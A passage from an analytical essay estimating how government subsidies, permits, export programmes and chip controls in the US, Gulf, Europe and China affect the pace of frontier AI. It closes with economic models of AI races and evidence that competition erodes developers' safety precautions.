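- On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to the region.
- On 15 May Trump and the UAE's president announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned 5 gigawatts of power. Reuters reported that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.
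- On 22 May OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, G42 and others announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt site on that campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

In return, the UAE promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it would build at home. The companies' project depended on the governments' agreement, and both sides announced their terms publicly, which makes this an unusually direct case of open cooperation.

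Private payments make the agreement harder to judge. Two weeks before the agreement, World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company partly owned by the Trump family, announced that MGX would use its dollar stablecoin for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. World Liberty earns interest on the reserves behind the stablecoin. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump took office, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had secretly agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. World Liberty said Trump was not involved in the transaction.

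The hidden payment from a foreign official who wanted chips comes closer than almost anything else in American AI policy to showing a concealed agreement, but no public record ties the money to the chips. Trump's advisers also had a policy reason to allow the sales, because they wanted the Gulf to build on American technology instead of Chinese. Biden's administration had supported Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 for similar reasons. Washington did not approve chips for G42 itself until November 2025, when it allowed up to 35,000, which is later and fewer than one would expect if the payment had secured the approval.

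The agreement's effect on frontier AI depends on whether chips or power were scarce. If chips were scarce, those sent to Abu Dhabi were unavailable to data centres elsewhere, such as in Texas, and the agreement mainly changed where chips were used. If power was scarce, a campus with its own gas and solar plants lets developers use chips sooner.

### The American export programme

The US government has since set up a programme to support sales of this kind. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to help groups of companies sell complete AI systems abroad. The administration now calls the programme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, lists five layers in a complete package: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications for particular industries.

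The order applies derisking to the foreign customers of AI companies. It lists loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies as ways to support sales. A federal guarantee would make it cheaper for a foreign ministry to borrow money for American servers, much as Nvidia's guarantees do for small cloud companies, but American taxpayers would bear the risk.

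Selected groups also get priority when they apply for export licences. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* describes the aim as winning customers who might otherwise buy from Chinese companies such as Huawei, which has expanded in Europe and Latin America. On 16 November 2026, Commerce announced the first groups and released the rule that extended licensing to five more countries. Part of what the programme offers is therefore faster processing of licences that Commerce itself controls.

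The results so far are mostly administrative. Companies submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026, and Commerce chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Selection gives the consortia access to government support but not an export contract. A second route opened on 30 November for groups that form around a specific sale and need to supply only the layers the buyer wants.

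*It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had warned in June against using the program to approve "deals industry would pursue anyway". The program's list of 33 consortia does little to remove that worry. Microsoft and IBM have sold to foreign governments for decades. Salesforce is also on the list (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*), and it already sells its business software around the world. The test will be whether federal loans and guarantees go to buyers who could not have paid without them.

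More foreign sales would give American developers more revenue for their next models. But the applications and security software in these packages are far from the frontier, and any data centre built for a foreign ministry competes with the laboratories for chips.

### Europe's computing plans

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had pledged three-quarters of that. The plan includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each, where European companies and researchers could train very large models.

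The EU will provide only part of the €20 billion. It is to pay up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match that. Private partners must find most of the rest and bear the risk of too few customers. Interest looked strong at first, with 76 proposals by June 2025, but these were expressions of interest that did not commit anyone to spend money. The EU did not finish changing the law to allow the scheme until January 2026, and no gigafactory was publicly known to be operating by early December.

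The EU has built smaller machines. It has chosen 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers. The largest, JUPITER, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. It is one of the world's most powerful public computers, but it has only a quarter of the chips planned for one gigafactory, and scientists in many fields share it.

Governments have not been big customers either. From 2013 to 2024, European public bodies committed about $3.7 billion to AI contracts, according to Stanford HAI, close to the $3.9 billion in American federal contracts. Britain, which is outside the EU, accounted for $1.6 billion of the European total, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. Spending has picked up, and Germany made 40 percent of its commitments in 2024.

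Europe and America differ far more in private investment than in public purchasing. Investors put $20.9 billion into European AI companies in 2025, 7 percent more than the year before, while American investment grew by 160 percent. Only $3.2 billion of the European money went to generative AI. The similarity in public purchasing suggests that government contracts explain little of the American boom.

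### Who gains from sovereign AI

European leaders justify much of this spending with the idea of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country controls itself. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four aims within the term: control over data that crosses borders, effective authority at home, freedom from outside domination, and recognition by other states. South Korea, for example, had a reason to want its own models after GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands, which South Korea governs, as disputed with Japan. Singapore's government built a model that handles Indonesian languages better than leading commercial ones.

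Suppliers have a commercial reason to promote sovereign AI, because a country that builds its own data centre has to buy chips that it would otherwise share with other customers of an American cloud. In 2024 Nvidia showed investors a world map of its sovereign AI projects and told them that nations were "awakening to the imperative" to produce their own AI. In August 2025 it said it expected more than $20 billion of revenue from such projects that financial year, roughly a tenth of its total.

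Yew and colleagues compare these sales to the oil concessions of the twentieth century, which gave Western companies control over resources in formally independent Middle Eastern countries. A government today may own the building but still depend on a foreign company for chips, software and repairs. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits. AI companies claim to supply a resource rather than extract one, and a buyer can in principle switch suppliers.

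Sovereign AI gives Nvidia and governments a shared interest in building more data centres, whether or not those centres advance the frontier. A national model for a small language may be worth having, but it duplicates much of the leading laboratories' earlier work. If chips are scarce, dozens of such projects could slow the leading laboratories slightly by leaving them fewer chips.

### Who pays, who decides and who can refuse

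| | China | UAE and Saudi Arabia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the money | Technology companies, guidance funds and state banks | State funds, mostly from oil and gas | Mainly private investors, with EU and national contributions |
| Who decides | Party leaders set aims; local officials and companies choose projects | Rulers and a few relatives and advisers | The Commission, national governments and private partners |
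| Who can say no | The Party, to any company | The rulers, and Washington through chip licences | Governments, parliaments, courts and investors, and Washington through chip licences |

The last row matters most for anyone who wants to slow frontier AI down. In China and the Gulf, a handful of people could order a pause, and no company could challenge them in court the way Anthropic challenged the Pentagon. The public in those countries has almost no way to demand a pause. In Europe, many bodies can delay a project, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of large models, including American developers. But few frontier developers are based in Europe, so it can restrain them mostly by limiting access to its market.

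The US government can use chip export controls to restrict AI development in China, the Gulf and Europe, though its leverage over China is shrinking as Chinese chips improve. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip exports even to EU members such as Poland and Portugal. A European gigafactory that runs on Nvidia chips would remain exposed to a similar rule.

Europe also helps test the claim that state support drives the boom. Its leaders want faster AI, have announced public money for it and talk constantly with industry, yet private investment in AI is less than a tenth of the level in the United States. The comparison can't isolate the effect of policy, because Europe also lacks other advantages, including cheap energy, a single capital market and technology companies with huge profits. But a government that wants to accelerate AI evidently needs companies with the money and skills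 to do it.

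## Whether the combination speeds up frontier AI

American companies already have the money and the engineers, so the question in the United States is how much more slowly they would develop AI without the state's help. Nobody can observe this directly, so economists estimate a policy's effect by comparing what firms or industries did when it affected them more with what others did when it affected them less.

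Public money crowds in private money when it leads companies to spend more of their own, for example because grant-funded research shows that an idea works and they then develop it. It crowds out private money when a company takes a subsidy for something it would have bought anyway, or when subsidised buyers push up prices and other buyers buy less as a result. The announcement of a large subsidised project is not enough to tell which is happening.

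### Three studies of public money

The strongest evidence for crowding in, where public research money leads companies to spend more of their own, comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025). The study used data on industries in rich countries and on individual French firms. Governments may give research money to industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would credit the money with growth that would have happened anyway. To avoid this problem, the study used military budgets, which rise and fall mainly because of security and politics. When a country's defence research budget grows, industries that usually receive a lot of it get more money, whatever their commercial prospects. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to spend roughly 5 percent more of their own money on research, and to hire more researchers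 with it.

That percentage can't be applied to frontier AI. A 10 percent increase in federal AI research would cost about $420 million. If it raised the four largest data centre builders' capital spending by 5 percent, they would have spent an extra $20 billion in 2025, almost $50 for every added public dollar. Capital spending isn't research spending, but that effect is still absurdly large. The estimate comes from industries such as aerospace, where government pays for a substantial part of the research, while federal money for AI research is about a hundredth of what these four companies spend on buildings and machines. Public funding is more likely to draw in private money when it supports early ideas that no company has yet taken up.

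Tax relief reaches the big companies more directly. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) studied the tax returns of more than 120,000 American firms from two periods when Congress let companies deduct more of the cost of equipment in the first year. An early deduction is worth more on equipment that firms normally write off slowly, such as telephone lines, than on computers, so the study compared industries that buy long-lived equipment with those that buy short-lived equipment. The tax change raised eligible investment by 10.4 percent in 2001–2004 and 16.9 percent in 2008–2010. It had no measurable effect on ineligible investment, which suggests that the tax change caused the increase.

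Small firms responded almost twice as strongly as big ones, and firms with little cash responded about 2.6 times as strongly as firms with plenty. An example from the study suggests why. If a firm buys $1 million worth of computers and can deduct half the cost at once, it gains only about $20,000 in present value, or 2 percent of the price, but its first-year tax bill falls by an extra $140,000. Those first-year savings matter more to a firm that struggles to borrow than to one with easy access to credit, which has more reason to consider the present value. Firms that owed no tax that year did not measurably respond, even though they could use the deductions later.

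Most of this points to a weak effect on frontier AI. Servers are short-lived equipment, the biggest buyers are huge, and loss-making laboratories are in the group that did not respond. Still, the effect is probably not zero. The largest firms in the study invested about 2.3 percent more for each one-cent increase in the present value of deductions per dollar of equipment. The 2025 tax law raised that value by nearly 7 cents for servers bought that year. This implies about 15 percent more investment at the old corporate tax rate of 35 percent, or around 9 percent at today's 21 percent.

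Nine percent is probably too high. The study covers two recessions and their aftermath, when equipment makers had spare capacity, but in 2026 they have long waiting lists. Zwick and Mahon also point out that comparing firms can't detect price increases that affect all of them.

Large technology companies may now respond more strongly to tax relief, because cash in hand matters more to them than it did two years ago. According to *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026), Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated $542.9 billion from their operations in the first nine months of 2026 and put $556.9 billion into capital spending. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over after capital spending. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $66.5 billion in the same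 months of 2025. But Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in a single quarter, so it is not short of credit.

The third study explains how a subsidy can raise spending without producing much more research. Most research spending is pay, and the number of trained scientists changes slowly. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially those of physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often worked on defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such raise, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Companies without federal money still have to match the higher salaries. In *Should the Government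 Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001), the economist Paul Romer criticised American policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without checking whether universities would train more of them.

Moretti and colleagues found that companies did hire more researchers, so higher wages don't always absorb the money. Their study and Goolsbee's cover different countries and periods, which may explain why the results differ. Federal AI grants are too small to affect salaries at OpenAI or Google. Goolsbee's argument is more useful for other inputs that suppliers can't increase quickly, such as memory chips and electrical transformers.

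### How much of a subsidy turns into computers

A product's supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase output when its price rises by 1 percent, and its demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases in response to the same rise. Suppose AI servers have a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 1, and the government pays 10 percent of the price.

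The price buyers pay falls by *x* percent, and the price sellers receive rises by the remaining 10 − *x* percent. Buyers want *x* percent more servers, and sellers offer 0.5 × (10 − *x*) percent more. These increases are equal when *x* is about 3.3.

Buyers therefore get about 3.3 percent more servers, and two-thirds of the subsidy goes to sellers through a higher price. If sellers can't increase output, the whole subsidy goes into the price. If the supply elasticity is 2, buyers get 6.7 percent more servers. The estimate for the tax write-off shrinks for the same reason. If the write-off makes companies want 9 percent more servers at the old price, they end up with about 3 percent more because the price rises.

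Suppose the government instead removes an obstacle, so that suppliers can deliver 10 percent more at any price. With the original elasticities, the price falls by about 6.7 percent and the quantity rises by 6.7 percent, twice as much as with the 10 percent subsidy. The elasticities are assumptions, but whenever the supply elasticity is below 1, expanding supply by a given percentage raises the quantity more than subsidising buyers by the same percentage. Permits and power may therefore matter more than money, if they are what is delaying construction.

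### What was scarce in 2026

Memory chips were in short supply. AI data centres had pushed up the cost of memory about fivefold and of storage about threefold since early 2025, according to an analyst at the research firm Omdia quoted in TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*. AI companies could still get more memory by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers, so their supply was less fixed than the world's. By August, large technology companies had committed nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory (Shilov, 2026, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*). A tax break lets these companies bid more, but it can't quickly increase the total supply because a new memory factory takes years to build.

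Higher prices also distort capital spending, the usual measure of the boom. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said more expensive memory and storage were among the reasons the company's capital spending would speed up in the first half of 2027, as the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Some of the growth in capital spending therefore reflects higher prices for the same computers.

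Electrical equipment has also been scarce. Before 2020, a large transformer usually took 24 to 30 months to arrive in the United States. The wait can now reach five years, according to Antena 3's *SUA riscă să piardă cursa pentru dominația AI cu China* (2026), a Romanian account of Bloomberg's reporting. Such equipment makes up less than 10 percent of a data centre's cost, but the centre cannot run without it. A subsidy for servers does nothing to relieve this shortage.

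The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the American data centres planned for 2026 would open late or not at all. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports that developers had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts of capacity for the year but had only about 5 gigawatts under construction. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so most of the remaining capacity could not open on schedule.

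Announcements are a poor baseline, though, because developers announce far more than they build. In Texas, the queue of large customers waiting for a grid connection grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 474 gigawatts in June 2026, more than five times the state's record peak demand. Data centres made up about 90 percent of the queue. In *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an investor at Andreessen Horowitz explains that developers often apply at several sites at once and that many have no customer yet. The firm invests in AI and wants faster connections, which makes his admission that many applications are weak more credible. Cancelling duplicate applications for the same project does not reduce what gets built. Sorting the real projects from the rest could speed up construction more than any loan, and was one reason the state paused new permits.

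Regulators can also make power available without waiting for new lines. In May 2026 Texas let a 760-megawatt data centre campus draw power from the gas plant next door, provided it could cut its use or switch to backup within 30 minutes of a request from the grid operator. But federal regulators rejected a plan for a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to send more power directly to Amazon's campus beside it. Utilities had argued that the plan would let the campus avoid grid fees and push costs onto other customers. Amazon and the plant's owner restructured their deal, and Amazon now pays for delivery like any other customer.

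It is less clear whether power or chips were the tighter limit. Late deliveries from outside suppliers held Microsoft's capital spending to $45.2 billion in the third quarter, instead of the planned $50 billion, while Nvidia still had customers waiting for chips. A faster grid connection adds computing power when finished chips are idle for lack of electricity, but when buildings are short of chips, it only changes which building gets them first. Both shortages probably occurred in 2026, at different companies, so the calculation for a 10 percent expansion in supply overstates what permits alone could have done.

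### Government measures that slow AI

The same governments that want faster AI also hold it back, often for unrelated reasons.

- **Tariffs.** Trump exempted servers and chips, but in 2025 he raised tariffs on steel and aluminium to 50 percent and put new ones on copper products, all of which go into transformers, power lines or buildings. American developers still depend on foreign equipment. Imports of large transformers from China rose from under 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Antena 3. Because electrical equipment is a small part of the total cost, a tariff on it mostly costs developers money. It costs them time only if suppliers decide to sell elsewhere.
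- **Energy policy.** The tax law of July 2025 that brought back the full write-off for equipment also phased out tax credits for new wind and solar plants. Solar plants and batteries made up most of the generating capacity that developers were adding to the American grid.
- **Immigration limits.** In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled workers from abroad, initially for one year. A frontier laboratory can easily pay this for a leading researcher, but a university or a small start-up often can't. If Goolsbee is right that research subsidies leak into wages because scientists are scarce, then admitting more scientists would achieve what the subsidies can't, and keeping them out does the opposite.
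- **Cuts to science.** Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, used changes in what Congress gave five federal agencies since the Second World War to estimate the effect of public research on business productivity. Non-military research raised it, but only in the long run. Congress largely refused the cuts that Trump requested for 2026, so they have probably not slowed frontier AI yet.
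- **Chip controls.** These slow Chinese developers. They slow the most advanced models only to the extent that Chinese laboratories would otherwise have built them or forced American ones to move faster, and any chips that stay out of China can go to American buyers.

A fair account of the combination has to subtract the effects of these measures. Some of them, especially the energy policy, affect the inputs that were scarce.

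### What the trends can show

If the measures of 2025 and 2026 sped up frontier AI, progress should have accelerated some time after they took effect. The main ones came in July 2025, when Trump signed the tax law and the order on data centre permits. Capital spending, training compute and model performance were all rising quickly before then.

Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $250 billion on capital projects in 2024. They spent $410 billion in 2025, about 64 percent more, and plan to spend nearly 80 percent more than that in 2026. Growth sped up after the tax law, but the companies also raised their 2026 plans by roughly $80–100 billion between January and July, when there was no new federal tax break of similar size. During those months, AI revenue was growing very fast and memory prices were rising. The tax law may have contributed, but the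 timing fits customer demand at least as well.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2024 that training compute for the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That growth continued through the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations and mostly came before large data centre subsidies. Developers now publish so little about their training runs that any change since 2025 is hard to detect.

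Epoch AI also combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and its GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown by around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. The acceleration came 15 months before the measures of July 2025, around the time developers began training models to reason step by step. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year since GPT-5, so progress after July 2025 continued at almost the same pace as before.

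A trend that began before a policy is weak evidence that the policy worked, because whatever started the trend may have continued. The steady pace since 2025 is also weak evidence that the policies had no effect, because power shortages might have slowed it by now without them. More importantly, it is too early to tell. A data centre that started construction under the July 2025 order would open between the summer of 2026 and early 2027, and a developer would then need months to train and test a model on it. Most of the permitting act's effects will come even later.

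### An estimate for each channel

Percentage gains in computing are easier to judge when converted into time. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a developer who gets 10 percent more of it is about three weeks ahead of schedule. If it grows 2.7-fold a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found for the leading company-owned computers, the gain is about five weeks. The 3 percent from the tax write-off is worth 1 to 1.5 weeks. Even if all federal AI research money went into frontier computing, which it doesn't, it would add about 1 percent to what the four companies spent in 2025, a gain of two to four days.

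If faster permits and grid connections let a tenth of new data-centre capacity open six months early, new capacity arrives 2.6 weeks earlier on average. If half of it opens six months early, the average gain is three months. The lower figure seems closer for now, because most data centres stand on private land and many need no federal environmental review.

The table gives the likely effect of each channel on leading American developers by the end of 2027, unless otherwise noted, compared with the same world without it. The figures are rough judgments based on the calculations above, and several could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

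| Channel | Direction | Rough size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research money and contracts | Faster | Days at most, though early grants may matter a lot over decades | High for the short run, low for the long run |
| Faster tax write-offs | Faster | One to two weeks | Medium |
| Permits, federal land and grid connections | Faster | Up to three weeks, perhaps a few months by 2030 | Medium on direction, low on size |
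| Government shareholdings | None visible | Close to zero | Medium |
| Cheaper credit from an expected rescue | Faster | Under a week, mostly at indebted builders | Low |
| Blocking or weakening state AI laws | Faster | Days to a few weeks | Low |
| Help with chip and software sales abroad | Unclear | More revenue, but fewer chips at home | Low |
| Tariffs on metals and equipment, and less support for wind and solar | Slower | Up to two weeks, more after 2027 | Low |
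| Immigration limits and science cuts | Slower | Under a week, growing over the years | Low |
| Chip controls, effect on American developers | Neutral or faster | Up to a week | Low |
| Chip controls, effect on Chinese developers | Slower | Probably months | Medium on direction, low on size |
| Chinese state funding and pressure to use Chinese chips | Mixed | Helps applications and chipmakers, may delay leading models | Low |

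The gains overlap, since extra money for servers doesn't help a company that is waiting for power. After subtracting the measures that slow development, the combination probably brings American frontier AI forward by two or three weeks by the end of 2027, with a plausible range of zero to about two months. Private investment, customer demand and new training methods explain far more of the pace. The speedup could be larger by 2030 if the permitting act shortens the wait for power.

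All of this assumes that the government would have left AI developers alone if it had not helped them. Someone who thinks a less friendly administration would have required official approval before each major release, or backed the slowdown that some laboratories called for in September 2026, should estimate a much larger speedup, perhaps many months. On that view, the state has sped up AI most by choosing not to restrict it, a contribution that budgets and permit files don't record.

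## What it does to the race between developers and between countries

State support that brings frontier AI forward by only a few weeks can still matter if it changes how carefully developers work. It might push them to take fewer precautions, or give one of them a lead so comfortable that it can take more. Economists and AI safety researchers have built models of races that help distinguish these cases.

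### A race without safety

The economists Glenn Loury (1979) and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) described firms racing for an invention. Each firm's spending sets its chance of success in any year, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize.

If three laboratories would each need five years on average to succeed alone, the average wait for the first success is 20 months, because together they have three times the chance of a success in any month. A subsidy that raises each laboratory's chance by 10 percent shortens the wait to about 18.2 months and leaves each with a one in three chance of winning. If only one laboratory gets the subsidy, the wait falls to about 19.4 months, and that laboratory's chance of winning rises to 35.5 percent.

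This assumes that the other laboratories don't react. In Loury's model, a firm commits its whole budget at the start. When a rival speeds up, the firm is less likely to win the prize, so it commits less. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm pays as it goes and stops when somebody wins. A faster rival shortens the time the firm has to pay, which makes a high rate of spending cheaper, so the firm speeds up too. Frontier AI has elements of both, because a company pays for a data centre mostly in advance but pays its researchers every month. Help for one laboratory could therefore lead its rivals to spend less or more.

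Both models leave out safety, so they can't show whether a faster race is a more dangerous one.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

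A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capability, the leader wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

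The follower's options explain the formula. To overtake the leader, the follower has to set its safety slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's. It would then win with a safety of about 0.2, an outcome worth about 0.2 to it. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which also comes to 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader had chosen a safety of 0.5, the follower could have won with a safety of about 0.3, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it would get from losing. The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to compete.

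Government can change the lead, the enmity or both:

| Government action | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Help for the leader | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Help for the follower | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Equal help for both | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rhetoric that doubles enmity | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Help for the leader plus that rhetoric | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The faster tax write-off and easier permits give developers nearly equal help, at least among the large American ones, so in this model they do no harm. In the last row, a government that widens the leader's advantage while persuading everyone that losing would be catastrophic ends up with less safety than if it had done nothing. The US government has done something similar by restricting China's access to chips and warning of Chinese dominance.

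Adding teams can also make disaster more likely. If enmity is at its maximum and each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 83 percent with two teams to 92 percent with five, because the top two teams are usually closer in capability when more teams compete.

The model is deliberately simple. Each team chooses only once, all teams feel the same enmity, only the winner can cause a disaster, and nobody can buy more capability. There are no customers who might avoid an unsafe product. The model doesn't represent time, so a subsidy can't make AI arrive sooner in it. Its numbers are useful for ranking situations but don't estimate the risk in any real one.

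### What later models add

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), teams buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Helping all teams equally changes the risk of disaster in this model, and the direction depends on how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. In one example, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. Cheaper computing then makes a disaster more likely if a 1 percent gain in performance reduces safety by more than 1 percent, and less likely if it reduces safety by less.

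For instance, if a 1 percent gain in performance reduces safety by 1.5 percent, a team that doubles its spending on both performance and safety lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by 16 percent. If the gain reduces safety by only 0.5 percent, the same doubling raises those odds by 19 percent. Nobody knows which case is closer to frontier AI, so a tax break for everyone's servers could raise or lower the risk.

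Jensen and colleagues found that a small subsidy to a single team often reduces safety, even if that team is somewhat more careful than its competitors. A very large subsidy increases safety, because the other teams can no longer compete and the favoured team can spend freely on precautions. No American measure so far comes near that size. A laboratory with such an advantage would also hold enormous power, a danger the model does not account for.

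Armstrong and colleagues had found, surprisingly, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race and more when they learn they are close. According to Jensen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, openness about capabilities usually reduces the risk on balance, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

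*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race over time between two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can race, pause or choose any speed in between, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

Whether firms race or keep to a safe pace depends on how dangerous it is to cross the safety line. In one version of the model, the hazard rate is constant above that line. Suppose that a firm's profit rises at a rate of 2 with its own progress and falls at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard rate is below 0.5, two evenly matched firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above 1, it no longer makes sense for both to race whatever happens. Between 0.5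 and 1, either outcome can last, because each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Both would earn more at the safe pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

In that middle range, a government could affect the race without spending money. If a president promises never to slow AI down, each developer has more reason to expect the others to race. A credible plan for a common limit would have the opposite effect. Faster safety research also helps because it lowers both thresholds.

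Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain. Laboratories test new models internally before releasing them, so a firm that breaks an understanding to keep to that pace can build a lead before its rival notices. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which would make a race harder to stop the longer it lasts. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another two-firm model, high risk makes each firm willing to stop if the other does. But when the firms can't observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, with each holding out for the other to give way.

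### Do people and companies behave this way?

These models assume that competitors calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how 338 people actually behaved. In each round, paired players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

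The preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In further analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent had done so, with the odds rising by over 80 percent in one estimate. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this result narrowly passed the usual statistical test in one version of the analysis and failed it in another. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas a laboratory might put everyone at risk.

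Evidence from real developers is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check new models for dangers, down from months for earlier models. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. That month OpenAI also published a safety policy under which it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped a stricter promise in February 2026. According to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer, if it had no significant lead over competitors, it would no longer commit to pausing development for lack of adequate safeguards.

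Two leading laboratories thus have policies that make their caution depend partly on what rivals do, much as the models assume. This is good evidence that companies are racing, but not that the government caused the race, because both policies concern rival developers and would make sense without federal support.

### How the two races feed each other

The race between companies and the race between countries could reinforce each other. Companies tell officials that rules would help China, officials leave the companies free to compete, and the companies release stronger models. Chinese developers respond with models of their own, which American companies cite as a reason to move faster.

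Parts of this loop are visible. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". A Chinese model had changed the timetable of at least one American laboratory. But it was a new model from Google that led Altman to declare a "code red" inside OpenAI that December. Day to day, American laboratories' most important competitors are each other.

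China's government, for its part, has reacted most clearly to American chip controls, by pushing for domestic chips. That is a contest over chip supplies, which is different from a race to build the most capable model first.

### Is China in the same race?

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of Chinese leaders racing for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also warned that American talk of such a race could help start one. Abiri notes that even critics of the race story accept that governments act on the belief that there is a race, whether or not it is true.

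China's official plans, which favour wide use of AI over building the most capable model, fit ÓhÉigeartaigh's view. Beijing's reluctance to accept Nvidia's H200 chips fits even better, because a government that wanted the world's best model as soon as possible would have taken them. Beijing may still be preparing for a longer race, and it could change course quickly if it came to believe superintelligence was near.

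Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in February 2025 that the company's main goal was artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work, and DeepSeek has a similar aim. China has developers in the race, but its government doesn't appear to have organised the country around winning it.

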